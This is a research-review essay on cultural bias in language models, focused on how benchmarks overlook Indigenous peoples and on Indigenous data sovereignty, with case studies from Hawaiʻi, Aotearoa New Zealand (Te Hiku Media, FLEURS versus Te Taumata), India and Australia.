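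If AI makes people in different countries write alike, the change should eventually show up in published text. Research abstracts show some sign of this, because an author's native language often leaves traces in their English. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) reports that those traces are weaker in abstracts from the years since language models became common. The traces weakened much further when a model rewrote the abstracts. That result is an upper limit on the effect, because few researchers have a model rewrite every sentence. Many may be glad to lose the traces if editors and reviewers treat them as mistakes.

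General measures of sameness are harder to interpret. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a human-computer interaction conference, cites an analysis of 880,000 texts in which language models made the writing more uniform and less complex but left the core content intact. But *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) found no sign that discussion on two political Reddit forums or on technical Stack Exchange sites became more uniform after ChatGPT appeared.

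Liu and Shu's null result corrects an apparent positive result that Liu had reported earlier. With some embedding models, longer texts get higher cosines regardless of content. Liu and Shu therefore replaced every post with a random one of about the same length and repeated the calculation. On the two largest technical sites, uniformity appeared to rise by 1.6 standard deviations after ChatGPT's release, but it rose by 1.9 and 2.1 with the random posts, because the answers had become longer.

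This problem probably doesn't affect the comparison of Indian and American essays. The groups wrote texts of similar length at the same time, and Liu and Shu judged that none of the five studies that combined this kind of design with commercial embeddings were at risk. They also reanalyzed short stories from an earlier experiment and confirmed that writers who had seen an AI's idea produced more similar stories. Their null result for the forums doesn't contradict the experiments, because nobody knows how many posts involved AI, and a strong effect on a few users would hardly change a whole site's average. They also didn't compare users from different countries.

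### Lasting effects and older tools

Every experiment on style described here measured texts that people wrote with the model's help, and none had participants write unaided afterwards. A Japanese employee who sent a blunt email with the model's help may therefore write as politely as before without it. Sakai and colleagues suggest that such emails could still change what recipients consider normal, and that recipients would then adjust their own style. That is plausible, but testing it would require following the same people for months.

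The effect on style also appears when people write in their own languages, at least in Japanese emails when the drafts were chosen for contrast. It is not known whether suggestions in Hindi would also remove the goddess and the cows from what people write about Diwali. The model might draw on more Indian text in Hindi, and writers might rely on its suggestions less than they do in English.

It is also unclear whether language models change what people write more than older tools do. None of the experiments gave a comparison group a spell checker, a search engine or a book of model letters. A search for "leave request email" also brings up polite, generic templates, and people copied such letters long before computers. A language model could have a larger effect because it suggests a phrase at every pause, or a smaller one because it can adapt to the writer. Researchers could test this by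 randomly assigning people to use a model, a page of templates or nothing, then asking everyone to write another email without help a week later.

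## What do standard tests miss about Indigenous peoples?

Most tests of cultural bias compare a model's outputs with the norms of countries or speakers of national languages. Few Indigenous peoples have a country of their own, and many of their members now mostly speak the majority's language. A test could therefore cover every country and still miss them.

"Indigenous" has no single international definition. The United Nations' 2007 declaration on the rights of Indigenous peoples does not define the word and recognizes that these peoples determine their own membership. Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization, a 1989 treaty, describes peoples who descend from the inhabitants of a place before conquest, colonization or the present borders, and who keep at least some of their own institutions. Under the convention, whether a people identifies itself as Indigenous is a fundamental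 criterion. The UN usually estimates that about 476 million Indigenous people, including the Māori, the Sámi, the Inuit and the Maasai, live in 90 countries.

### Why tests leave them out

Surveys such as the World Values Survey draw national samples, and researchers average the answers by country. Benchmarks tend to start with languages that have official status and plenty of text. *La Leaderboard* (2025), a test suite for Spain and Latin America, did not yet include any of Latin America's Indigenous languages when it appeared.

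Test items also need an answer key, usually from a written source, which is a problem when the subject is an oral tradition. *Which India Survives Translation?* (Rathore, 2026) had Claude and Gemini tell stories from three Indian traditions. One was the Pabuji epic, which priest-singers in Rajasthan perform beside a painted scroll. Rathore used an embedding model to compare the models' versions with 11 passages from an English translation. Similarity averaged 0.73 for English prompts and 0.47 for Hindi prompts.

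Rathore interprets the drop as a loss of fidelity to the tradition. But the embedding model was trained mainly on English, so a Hindi story would probably score low against an English text no matter how faithful it was. The singers also perform the epic in Rajasthani, not Hindi. Pabuji's devotees are not usually counted among India's Indigenous peoples, but this test would not work at all for a people with no published translation of its epics.

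### How a national average hides a people

Suppose a survey interviews 1,800 people in a country where one Indigenous people makes up 4% of the population. A representative sample includes 72 of them. If they average 2 on a ten-point question and everyone else averages 8, the national average is

$$0.04 \times 2 + 0.96 \times 8 = 7.76.$$

A model that answers 7.76 matches the country's average exactly, but its answer is 0.24 points from the majority's average and 5.76 points from the Indigenous people's. If the model had first answered 7 and its developer had tuned it to fit the country better, the tuning would have moved its answer further from the Indigenous average.

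Comparing whole distributions helps only a little. If all of the 4% answer no to a question and everyone else answers yes, a model that always answers yes still scores 0.86 out of 1 on the similarity measure that Durmus and colleagues used.

Seventy-two answers are enough to detect a six-point gap, because if individual answers have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the margin of error on the group's average is about 0.6 points. Researchers could sometimes report such a group separately, as long as the survey asked people which group they belong to and the interviewers reached remote communities and spoke their languages. For a people that makes up 0.4% of the population, the sample would include about seven respondents, and the margin of error would be about 1.9 points.

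### Do factual tests shut out oral knowledge?

SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark from 2024, has 4,326 short questions, each meant to have a single indisputable answer. One asks for the founding year of Sonsón, a municipality in Colombia. The date comes from an official record, and an answer based on what people remember of the place before the municipality existed would get no credit.

Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026), in *Whose Facts Count?*, tried to measure how strongly such tests favor one kind of knowledge. They scored questions from 0 to 2 on each of six features, so the worst possible total is 12:

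- a Western frame of reference
- dependence on English-language archives
- insistence on a single answer
- a focus on individuals rather than groups
- absence or colonial framing of the Global South
- exclusion of oral and community knowledge

They applied this rubric to SimpleQA and to 600 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on which of two anonymous models answered better. For comparison, they wrote 50 items, ten each on oral traditions, community knowledge, the history of the Global South, non-Western science, and contested questions. These items averaged 0.64, compared with 1.78 for SimpleQA and 1.07 for Arena. They conclude that the rubric can distinguish narrow tests from inclusive ones.

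Almost all of the difference comes from one feature, dependence on English archives. The last column of the table shows the total without the score for that feature.

| | Average total | English archives | Other five features |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 1.78 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Chatbot Arena prompts | 1.07 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| The researchers' own items | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.64 |

Every SimpleQA question and every Arena prompt scored 1 for dependence on English archives, even though about a quarter of the Arena prompts were in other languages. Every item the researchers wrote scored 0, even though they say published archives can confirm those answers too. Without this feature, the gap between SimpleQA and their own items shrinks from 1.14 to 0.14, and the Arena prompts do much better than the items designed to be inclusive. The headline comparison therefore mostly reflects an assumption built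 into the scoring.

The scores for the other features are shaky too. Two raters in the study independently scored 52 of the questions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement even after discussing their differences was 0.57 on English archives, −0.24 on individualism and −0.40 on the Global South. The two negative values are worse than chance. This statistic can't be calculated when every score is the same, so at least one rater must have given some questions a score other than the uniform 1.

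Some scoring errors work in SimpleQA's favor. The automated scoring behind the main results marked 76% of the questions as not insisting on a single answer, although OpenAI required one for all of them. Other scores seem perverse. One of the worst totals, 7, went to a question about the year a former president of Pakistan became Speaker of the National Assembly, so deleting questions about Pakistan could improve SimpleQA's measured cultural responsiveness.

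The study's simple counts are better evidence. Fewer than 0.1% of the questions relied mainly on community or social sources. Of 128 questions about Colombia, 117 asked for the founding dates of municipalities, and one contributor appears to have written all 117. These counts show that SimpleQA draws on a narrow range of sources. Its rules make that hard to avoid, because much oral history has no single fixed version to put in an answer key. The counts don't measure how well models handle oral history, since Zahra and colleagues examined only the questions and did not test any models.

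### What teachers in Hawaiʻi have noticed

People who know a culture can judge a model's output without a written answer key. For *I Would Never Trust Anything Western*, Mhasakar, Baker-Ramos and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15 educators and interviewed four at public schools in Hawaiʻi with programs taught in Hawaiian. One interviewee said that ChatGPT presented the colonization of Hawaiʻi in a positive light. Another had to push the model to use Hawaiian words and kept getting phrases like "lush tropical paradise". A third had seen vocabulary that matched no known Hawaiian source. That teacher got better results by asking for an Indigenous Hawaiian perspective, but found it strange that a request for a lesson in Hawaiian did not already imply one.

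The teachers were more favorable to AI than the study's title suggests. Twelve of the 15 said they would use a tool designed for Hawaiian immersion teaching, and the other three were unsure. But four of the 15 had never used AI, and another six had used it only occasionally and knew little about it. The study is useful for identifying kinds of errors, but not for estimating how common they are.

*Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with 22 educators at two elementary schools on Oʻahu, found similar problems. Half of the educators reported that they had personally encountered biased output. One had noticed ChatGPT mixing up two traditional stories about Māui, one about finding the islands and the other about the sun. Others complained of hula skirts in every picture and of missing ʻokina, a letter that marks a catch in the throat.

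The participants also objected that models treat Hawaiian culture as a thing of the past. When the researchers showed them an AI picture of a "modern classroom in Hawaiʻi", some said it looked like the 1980s. The first AI picture of hukilau, a traditional way of fishing, was a historical line drawing. These reactions may be slightly inflated, because each workshop began with a short talk about AI and its biases, and the researchers had picked most of the examples.

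### Counting stories about Native Americans

*Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024) contains the largest direct count of how models portray an Indigenous population. The researchers collected 500,000 short texts from five models released in 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The prompts asked for stories about Americans at school, at work and at home, and did not mention race. The researchers report that the models left out, subordinated or stereotyped every minority group studied, including Native Americans.

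Vassel, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychosocial Impacts of Generative AI Harms*, looked more closely at the 150,000 stories set in classrooms. Only 47 discussed Native Americans, or about one in 3,200. More than three-quarters of those treated Native Americans as a historical subject that somebody else was studying. In one, a girl named Amy excels at social studies and writes empathetic essays about "displaced Native Americans". When the student was Native American, the stories tended to treat success as a surprise. For example, a student named Ben is good at economics, has "defied stereotypes" and inspires people back home.

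The figure of 47 can't be compared directly with the Native American share of the population, because most of the stories gave characters a first name and no ethnicity. A prompt about social studies is also likely to produce a story about history. Still, at most 11 of the 150,000 stories discussed Native Americans as anything other than a historical subject, even though the prompts covered 15 school subjects. No comparable count seems to exist for current models, although repeating this one would be cheap.

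The closest recent evidence comes from Leaver (2025), who in August 2025 asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-5, to draw "an Australian's house" and "an Aboriginal Australian's house". It drew a red-brick suburban home for the first and a hut with a fire in a rural setting for the second, although most Aboriginal people live in cities and towns. Two pictures can't show how often this happens, but researchers could easily repeat the test a thousand times and also ask for written descriptions.

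### When ignorance looks like fairness

India officially recognizes more than 730 Scheduled Tribes, many of which regard themselves as Indigenous. *FairI Tales* (Nawale, Khan and colleagues, 2025) included 19 of these tribes in a test of 14 models, along with castes, religions and regional groups. In one task, a model reads about two people from different groups and has to pick one, although the story gives no reason to prefer either. It might have to say whether a Gond or a Marathi candidate is more likely to win a scholarship. The researchers compared how often the model picked each group in good situations and in bad ones.

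The tribes fared worse than India's major regional groups, but the models linked them to stereotypes less often than they linked castes or religions to theirs. Nawale and colleagues attribute this to underrepresentation, meaning that the training data contained too little about the tribes for the models to learn the stereotypes. That is plausible, and it exposes a weakness in stereotype tests, since a model can score well for a people who barely appear in its training data.

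Refusals show a similar gap. When the situation was bad, GPT-4o declined to choose between groups in 72% of cases involving religions and 61% involving castes, but only 43% involving tribes. Perhaps its safety training covered familiar kinds of prejudice better than unfamiliar ones. *IndoBias* (2026), a test covering 336 demographic groups in Indonesia, contrasts the well-documented stereotypes about the Javanese with the "invisibility bias" affecting hundreds of small communities in Papua, Borneo and East Nusa Tenggara.

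*LIBRA* (2025), a New Zealand test, is meant to separate ignorance from prejudice. It has more than 160,000 test cases built from local articles, and it allows for words that a model doesn't recognize. When researchers asked models to continue a sentence starting "My karani", which uses a Māori word for grandmother, Llama-3's continuation was about a car or a 3D-printed model, and the much older GPT-2's was about a cup of coffee. Testing such a model for prejudice against Māori grandmothers makes little sense, because it doesn't recognize that the sentence is about one.

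Models can also produce prejudiced text about Māori people in English. *Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2023) gives an example of text from an early model that associated Māori men with breaking the law. The same text contained invented facts about New Zealand, such as that driving without insurance is an offence there.

### Invented words

Chatbots have progressed unevenly in Indigenous languages. In March 2023, the journalist Joel Maxwell found that ChatGPT "could never pass for a sane human in Māori", while Microsoft's Bing chatbot instantly wrote him a love song that made perfect sense (*Speaking my indigenous language with new AI*). By 2025, ChatGPT and similar chatbots could speak Māori, according to Royal Society Te Apārangi, New Zealand's science academy.

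Fluency does not guarantee knowledge, however. Wizwand's *Multi-task Language Understanding on Global MMLU-Lite Māori*, a table on a site that collects benchmark results, lists a best score of 55% in January 2026, where guessing would earn about 25%. It has no English scores for comparison and includes none of the leading commercial models. As with the Telugu version of MMLU, even a perfect score would be little evidence that a model knows the culture of the people who speak the language.

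For smaller languages, the main evidence comes from specialized tasks:

- **Skolt Sámi.** Researchers gave ChatGPT dictionary entries and asked it to identify the right one for each word in a sentence. *DAG* (2024) reports good results overall, although ChatGPT was not proficient in the language and in one case invented a word form that the dictionary did not contain.
- **Gitksan and Arapaho.** GlossLM, a model that labels parts of words for linguists, produced labels absent from its training vocabulary for 4.5% of word parts in Arapaho and 44.8% in Gitksan, the language of a First Nation in British Columbia (*CWoMP* (2026)). Its Gitksan training set had only a few sentences, so some of the unfamiliar labels may have been correct.
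- **Bribri, Guaraní and Orizaba Nahuatl.** Dhawan, Driggers-Ellis and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Long-Context Translation for Cultural Image Captioning*, won a contest for describing cultural images in these languages, beating the baseline by 123% to 164% in development tests. That sounds impressive, but a system that improves by 164% on a score of 10 out of 100 still gets only 26. Their system also wrote each caption in Spanish before translating it, so a detail that the Spanish caption missed was unlikely to reach the final one.

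None of these figures measures how often an ordinary chatbot invents words in an Indigenous language. The closest evidence is a small Australian test from late 2025. The Point's *What teachers need to know before using AI for Indigenous education* (2025) describes asking ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot for a Welcome to Country, a ceremony in which the traditional owners of a place welcome visitors. ChatGPT supplied an Acknowledgement of Country, a different statement that anyone may make, and kept calling it a Welcome. Copilot explained the difference correctly but then added unrequested phrases in an Indigenous language, using words that don't exist. When the testers objected, it removed the phrases without acknowledging the error.

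Other Australian work is qualitative. Bennett, Liddelow-Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *AI and Settler-colonial Cis-hetero Hegemony*, analyzed how language models answered a single question about the purpose of life. Carlson and Worrell (2026), in *‘No accountability, no checks and balances, no responsibility’*, asked Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people how they encounter AI in daily life. Such studies can identify harms that a benchmark would miss, but they can't show whether one model, or one version of a model, is better than another.

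There is very little evidence on how models portray Indigenous peoples. The only large count of stories is three years old and covers one country. Recent work on Latin American and Sámi languages tests language skills and barely examines how models portray the people who speak them. There seem to be no direct measurements for Indigenous peoples in Africa, such as the San and the Maasai.

### Why not add an Indigenous category?

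Adding an "Indigenous" row to the existing benchmarks would average over peoples, which creates the same problem as averaging over a country. If one people averages 2 on a question and another averages 8, a model that answers 5 matches the category's average but neither people's. *Tackling Bias in Pre-trained Language Models* (2023) also warns that researchers can't simply apply existing bias-reduction techniques to underrepresented societies. Even a single people may be too broad a unit. Mhasakar and colleagues interviewed a teacher at a rural school on Maui who mostly uses stories from the school's own town, because his students respond to them best.

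A benchmark's makers also have to see its questions and answers, even if they don't publish them, and they have no right to see some Indigenous knowledge. *IKTRACE* (2026), a system that finds Indigenous knowledge in academic papers about the Canadian Arctic, deliberately leaves out sacred and undocumented knowledge. Its categories, which researchers developed with Inuit partners, may not suit other peoples, and community members have yet to check its results. If a user asks about a restricted ceremony, the best response may be to decline, but that would count as a failure under an ordinary answer key, and a model that revealed the secret would score higher.

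Someone also has to decide which answers on a test are correct. The educators in Zhao and colleagues' workshops said that a Hawaiian proverb or story often has no definitive version, and that they judge an interpretation by who taught the person giving it. One of them put the question as "Who's your teacher?" An outsider who compares a model's answer with a book cannot make that judgment, and may have no right to make it on the community's behalf.

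Insiders don't always agree on what is biased. Most participants found a math problem about picking pineapples offensive, because pineapple plantations played a part in the colonization of Hawaiʻi, but some saw no bias in it. Many teachers in Hawaiʻi have recently moved there from the mainland, and participants in one workshop had never heard of the ʻohe kāpala, a carved bamboo stamp for decorating cloth. If a benchmark's designers recruited "people in Hawaiʻi" and kept only the answers on which four out of five agreed, the benchmark could easily reflect the newcomers' view.

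Some useful tests avoid most of these difficulties. Comparing pictures or descriptions of two Australians' houses requires no restricted knowledge, and neither does counting how often stories place Native Americans in the past. A test could also give a model credit for telling a school to invite a traditional owner to give the Welcome, rather than writing one for the school. The thick evaluation that Qadri, Diaz and colleagues propose is a better starting point for tests that depend on the meaning of a story or ceremony, because community members would first decide which questions an outsider may ask.

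## What does Indigenous data sovereignty ask of those who build and test models?

Advocates use the term Indigenous data sovereignty for the right of Indigenous peoples to govern the collection, ownership and use of data about them, their lands and their cultures. For language models, that data includes the recordings and texts developers train on and the questions researchers use as tests. A community exercises a small part of this right when it decides which questions outsiders may ask about its stories.

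Brown, West and colleagues (2026), in *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty*, treat Indigenous data sovereignty as a question of whose law applies. On this view, data about a people should fall under that people's own laws, not those of the country where it is stored. This goes further than privacy, which protects individuals and which they can usually waive. A language or a creation story has no single owner, so one speaker's permission doesn't settle whether a company may use it.

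### From OCAP to CARE

First Nations in Canada have asserted such rights against the federal government since 1998, according to *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026). Their principles are known as OCAP, for ownership, control, access and possession. Possession is the most practical of the four, because a ministry that keeps a First Nation's health records on its server can copy them even if the First Nation owns them.

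In 2018, Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori data sovereignty network, published six principles based on Māori concepts such as rangatiratanga (authority), whakapapa (genealogy) and kaitiakitanga (guardianship). Māori data is a taonga, or treasured possession, with ties to particular people and places. A developer who uses a recording of someone's great-grandmother therefore has obligations to her descendants, even if the developer only needs examples of vowel sounds.

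In the same year, Maiam nayri Wingara, an Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander collective, published data sovereignty principles for Australia. These include Indigenous control over data from its creation onward, and data detailed enough for individual communities to use. Even an accurate values survey would fail the second requirement if it reported only one average for the whole of Australia.

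The Global Indigenous Data Alliance followed in 2019 with the CARE principles: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The Alliance meant CARE to complement the 2016 FAIR principles, which say research data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR mostly covers technical practices, such as using permanent identifiers, clear descriptions and standard formats.

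As Brown and colleagues point out, FAIR does not require open data. It only requires clear conditions of access, so a locked archive with a good catalog entry could satisfy both sets of principles. Problems arise when researchers treat a free download as the mark of good practice, which is common in machine learning.

### A tribal radio station builds a speech model

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has had to work out what these principles mean for AI. It dates from 1990 and represents five iwi (tribes), according to Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*. For decades it has recorded interviews with elders who grew up speaking Māori, partly so that listeners could learn from their speech. It wanted to transcribe this archive to make it more accessible, but doing so by hand would take an enormous amount of time.

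*Fit for our purpose, not yours*, by Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, describes how the station responded. A community campaign gathered nearly 400 hours of speech paired with text, which Te Hiku used to train its first speech recognition model. It later trained a second model from scratch on its own data, to handle both Māori and New Zealand English. For new training data, one person transcribed each archive recording and a senior language expert checked the transcript.

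The usual measure of such a model is the word error rate,

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N},$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of words that the model gets wrong, leaves out and adds, and $N$ is the number of words in the correct transcript. Te Hiku's rate fell from 27% to 10%, or from about one word in four to one in ten. Its model has 120 million parameters (adjustable weights), compared with 1,550 million for the large version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. Scoop (2024) reported 92% accuracy for Te Hiku's tools, which would be an error rate of about 8% if it refers to words.

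These rates come from Te Hiku's own benchmark, Te Taumata, which contains about ten and a half hours of speech by 37 people. Its most important part has four speakers, all born before 1930, who learned Māori at home with little influence from English. Te Hiku wants learners to hear and imitate that sound. As its model improved on these speakers, it became slightly worse on younger first-language speakers and on people who switch between Māori and English. Te Hiku accepted this trade-off. A company would probably have made the opposite choice, because most of its customers would be younger. Both choices are defensible, and data sovereignty is largely about who makes them.

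### Why Te Hiku would not sell

Te Hiku has turned down several companies that offered to commercialize its data. Its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, explained the refusal in Context's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages* by saying, "Ultimately, it is up to Māori to decide whether Siri should speak Māori", a decision that a sale would have passed to the buyer.

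Te Hiku Media won't give its data away. It argues in its Kaitiakitanga License that if Māori simply opened access to their tools, data and knowledge, they would further allow others to colonize them digitally. The organizations best placed to exploit a free dataset are those with the most computers and engineers, and few of them are Māori.

Te Hiku Media's terms differ between products. People who upload recordings to Kaituhi, its transcription tool, remain the guardians of those recordings, but they may not use the tool to build Māori datasets or language models. Customers also remain the guardians of data they send to Te Hiku Media for processing through its programming interface. But Te Hiku Media becomes the guardian of any speech that users share through Rongo, its pronunciation app, and may train its own models on it. A technology company might ask its users for similar rights, but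 Te Hiku Media promises to use the speech only in ways that fit Māori values and help revive the language.

The license allows some access, with priority for requests from Indigenous communities and from organizations that support their languages (Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License*). A New Zealand government lab uses it, with Te Hiku Media's permission, as the default for Māori cultural content (*Digital.govt.nz's Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*). The Māori ethicist Karaitiana Taiuru has proposed five more licenses based on it.

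### Who gave OpenAI the right?

OpenAI released Whisper in September 2022 after training it on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. This included 1,381 hours of Māori, more than three times what Te Hiku's campaign had collected. Te Hiku's language project, Papa Reo, responded with a post that called Whisper a case study in colonization. Willison (2023) quotes the main questions Papa Reo asked about both Whisper and FLEURS, a Google speech benchmark. It asked where the developers got their Indigenous data, who gave them access, and who gave them the right to make something new from it and release that openly.

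Even if the audio was already public, that doesn't obviously mean families agreed to let a company use it to build a product. A family that lets a radio station broadcast a grandmother's interview has agreed that people may listen to her, and in 2022 few families could have imagined a company asking to use her voice this way. OpenAI did not respond when Context asked for comment.

Jones's complaint was partly about quality. In 2024 he told Scoop that global companies were building Māori tools without any proficient speakers. Small errors can change the meaning of a Māori word: keke is a cake, kēkē an armpit and kekē a creak. Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) gives these examples in an account of a new tool by the computer scientist Te Taka Keegan that reads Māori text aloud. Keegan built it on the voice of one consenting speaker, the translator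 and teacher Ngaringi Katipa.

The wider dispute continues in late 2026. At an Indigenous technology summit in November, the technologist Amber Craig compared today's data collection to the surveying and taking of Māori land. Craig advised keeping data in Māori hands, Hill (2026) reports in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*.

### The same language in two datasets

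FLEURS and Te Taumata both test speech recognition in Māori, and they show how CARE can conflict with open data. Google publishes FLEURS under a license that lets anyone copy, adapt or sell it as long as they give credit. It is close to ideal by FAIR's standards because researchers can find it easily, download it in minutes and compare 102 languages.

Duncan and colleagues marked the Māori part as they would a student's work and judged it poor. The sentences, translated from Wikipedia, contain mistakes typical of beginner and intermediate learners. For example, the translator described heavy traffic with a word for physical or emotional weight. The sentences mention Māori people four times, always about their arrival in New Zealand some 800 years ago. Two of the four speakers have poor pronunciation, and some recordings don't match the text. In one passage, the speaker misreads 5 of 15 words,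 so a model that transcribed the recording perfectly would get an error rate of 33%.

| | Te Taumata | FLEURS (Māori) |
|---|---|---|
| Different sentences | 4,588 | 421 |
| Different words | 6,402 | 2,033 |
| Speakers | 37 | 4 |
| Who can get it | People Te Hiku agrees to work with | Anyone |

The table somewhat overstates the difference, because Te Taumata's totals include eight speakers of New Zealand English. Still, Te Taumata is clearly the better test, and outsiders can't download it. Duncan and colleagues withhold it to protect the language community's sovereignty, though others who work on Māori speech recognition contact them to collaborate. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted their paper for its datasets and benchmarks track anyway.

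It would be hard for Te Hiku to publish Te Taumata and still follow CARE. Authority to control means being able to refuse a use, which Te Hiku could not do under a license like that of FLEURS. Even a stricter license would be difficult to enforce against someone who downloaded the data anonymously. FAIR is also meant to let machines find and reuse data with as little human help as possible, whereas Te Hiku wants to talk with prospective users first.

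If the test is withheld, though, a developer that has never spoken to Te Hiku will probably keep using FLEURS, because it is available, and report progress on bad Māori. Te Hiku's model became steadily worse on FLEURS as it improved on the oldest speakers. Duncan and colleagues suggest that this is because FLEURS contains no speech like that of the oldest speakers. That is likely part of the reason, but the model also became worse on younger speakers in Te Taumata, so it may have become more specialized. Outside researchers could help settle this if they had both datasets.

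### Does poor performance justify collecting more data?

Much of the disagreement comes down to a short argument:

1. Models serve some Indigenous peoples badly.
2. More data from those peoples would make the models serve them better.
3. If more data would make the models serve a people better, developers should collect it.
4. So developers should collect more data from those peoples.

The first premise looks true wherever anyone has tested it, although there is little evidence on how models portray Indigenous peoples. Whether the second is true depends on the data. Training a model on the mistranslated sentences in FLEURS could teach it incorrect Māori. Good recordings would help a model transcribe speech, but they wouldn't necessarily stop it from stereotyping Hawaiians, for example by drawing them all in hula skirts.

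The argument depends mostly on the third premise, that needing data makes it permissible to take it. Suppose a clinic gives a small community poor care because it has few of their medical records. The clinic has a good reason to ask for more records, but it isn't entitled to take them.

The community might also say no, for sensible reasons. It may prefer that a model have no information about a restricted ceremony, or even that a model not use its language at all rather than use it fluently but incorrectly. New Zealand has about 71,000 highly proficient Māori speakers, and its government wants a million people to speak basic Māori by 2040. Most of those would be learners, who can't easily tell when a chatbot makes a mistake and may well copy it.

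The third premise also depends on the assumption that the people who supply the data will benefit. Craig fears that offshore companies will instead take the value of Māori data and sell Māori knowledge and genealogy back to Māori. Michael Running Wolf, a Native American AI ethicist, told Context that companies have no legal obligation to pay communities for data or even to let them see it. He suggested an Indigenous data cooperative as one option, which could compensate communities for their data and speed up research.

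But being left out does harm too. The Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, a joint commitment from September 2026, warns that inaccurate translation can lead to misunderstanding, exclusion and poor decisions. Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation have joined the coalition behind it, according to ABC News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (2026). The amount of harm depends on what other languages a person speaks. Nearly all Māori speakers can use a chatbot in English, but a farmer who speaks only a small Indigenous language has no other language to use, and bears much of the harm if leaders refuse to share data.

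Indigenous people hold differing views on AI and data sovereignty. In the International Land Coalition's *A message from the Co-Chairs*, Indigenous representatives reject the idea that they oppose modernity and call AI a potentially powerful tool for reviving languages, provided that communities consent and keep ownership. Jones agrees that generative AI can help. Taiuru compares data to land and warns that peoples without sovereignty over their data will be "re-colonised". In a blog post, he also criticizes Māori who coined terms for phones and printers but didn't share them, and an online Māori dictionary that charges its users. He writes that people complain only when outsiders threaten a Māori business.

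No single body could speak for all Indigenous peoples. The United States alone has 575 federally recognized tribes, and Tallgrass Institute's *From Tribal Digital Sovereignty to Values-Aligned Due Diligence* notes that each may take a different approach to AI. One tribe's permission to a developer therefore doesn't extend to the others.

Changing the third premise can repair the argument: if more data would help, developers should ask for it and collect what the people agree to give. The Gates commitment already calls for consent and local ownership, but it also calls for making non-proprietary data "open to every builder". A speaker who agrees to open release agrees to every later use by anyone, including uses that nobody has thought of yet. Te Hiku's license exists to avoid that. The word "non-proprietary" might exempt an archive like Te Hiku's, in which case the two approaches could coexist.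 Small communities would then need to know that they can keep their data proprietary before someone helps them record it.

### A published test is also training data

Researchers can similarly argue that current tests leave out Indigenous peoples, so somebody should publish a benchmark that would reveal the failures. The same replies apply, and developers can also train on the benchmark once it is online, deliberately or by accident. For example, a University of Waikato report on Māori language models lists FLEURS and the translation benchmark it came from among its data sources.

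Suppose a model can answer a share $a$ of a test's questions correctly, and its developer has unknowingly trained it on a share $c$ of the questions, whose answers it now remembers. Its score will be about

$$a + c\,(1-a).$$

If half of a test's questions have leaked, a model that would have scored 40% scores 70%. Ousidhoum and colleagues suspected that something similar had happened with the questions about China in BLEnD, a quiz on everyday customs. A leak would harm an Indigenous community in two ways, because a company would have its cultural material and the test would no longer show whether the company's model was any good.

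### What can a community enforce?

A community can best prevent developers from training on its test questions by never handing them over. Te Hiku's approach therefore works well for models that it can run itself, but less well for commercial chatbots, which run on the developer's computers. To test one, the community has to send in its questions and rely on the company's promise not to keep them. Changing the questions regularly would limit the damage if the company broke that promise, but writing good ones takes experts' time.

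A community can also consent to one use at a time by keeping the data on its own server and deciding each request separately. It can let researchers run their programs there, so that only the results leave. But if the result is a trained model, some of what was in the data leaves with it. Consent also has to come from the right people. Katipa could agree to the use of her own voice, but that doesn't settle who may decide about the language.

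Local Contexts takes a lighter approach, providing digital labels that communities can attach to recordings, photographs and datasets to state where they come from and how people should treat them, such as not using them commercially. Institutions can add notices to their own collections to acknowledge Indigenous interests in them. Brown and colleagues see such labels as a way to make Indigenous authority visible to people who find the data later. This matters because nobody can govern data without knowing it exists, and Brown and colleagues say New Zealand's universities don't know how much Māori research data they hold.

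Labels don't block a download, though, and a program that collects web text may save the text without its label. The New Zealand government lab tries to prevent this by writing the license into the image, report or video itself. That should help an honest user, but it won't stop a developer who ignores the license or whose software doesn't check for one.

*IKTRACE*, the October 2026 system for finding Indigenous knowledge in Arctic research papers, covers only material that is already public. Researchers at Carleton University in Canada and their Inuit partners began work on its nine categories at a workshop about muskoxen in January 2024. Two of the partners' priorities were to preserve Inuinnaqtun, an endangered Inuit dialect, and to ensure proper credit for it, for example by naming the elder who developed a new word. The researchers then ran several language-processing tools over 417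 papers and reports, about 31,000 pages.

The simplest tool looks for names of people, places, organizations and types of knowledge. An expert checked a fifth of its results and accepted 95% of those checked. It was harder to find sentences that present Inuit in a particular role, such as contributor to research or passive subject of it. Three experts reviewed 105 of these sentences and judged 65% to be in the right category. Neither figure measures how much the system missed, because the experts reviewed only what it had found.

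*IKTRACE* lets communities see what others have already published about them, which they would need to know before they could correct it or object. It doesn't enforce anything, and it isn't a test of language models. An index that helps Inuit find scattered pieces of their knowledge would also help a company find that knowledge, so it matters who can search it.

The researchers also write that all their models were closed commercial ones accessed over the internet, but at least two of them, GLiNER and MiniLM, are open models that anyone can run on their own computer. The difference matters little when analyzing published papers, but it would matter to a community that wanted to analyze private interviews without sending them to a company.

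### Can anyone take data back after training?

A community can ask a website to delete a dataset, and sometimes the website does. The Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which documents a family of Indigenous languages in North America, demanded that AI repositories delete data improperly extracted from it. But deleting the files doesn't change a model already trained on them. Training spreads the influence of each recording over millions of weights, and there is no list of which weights came from which speaker.

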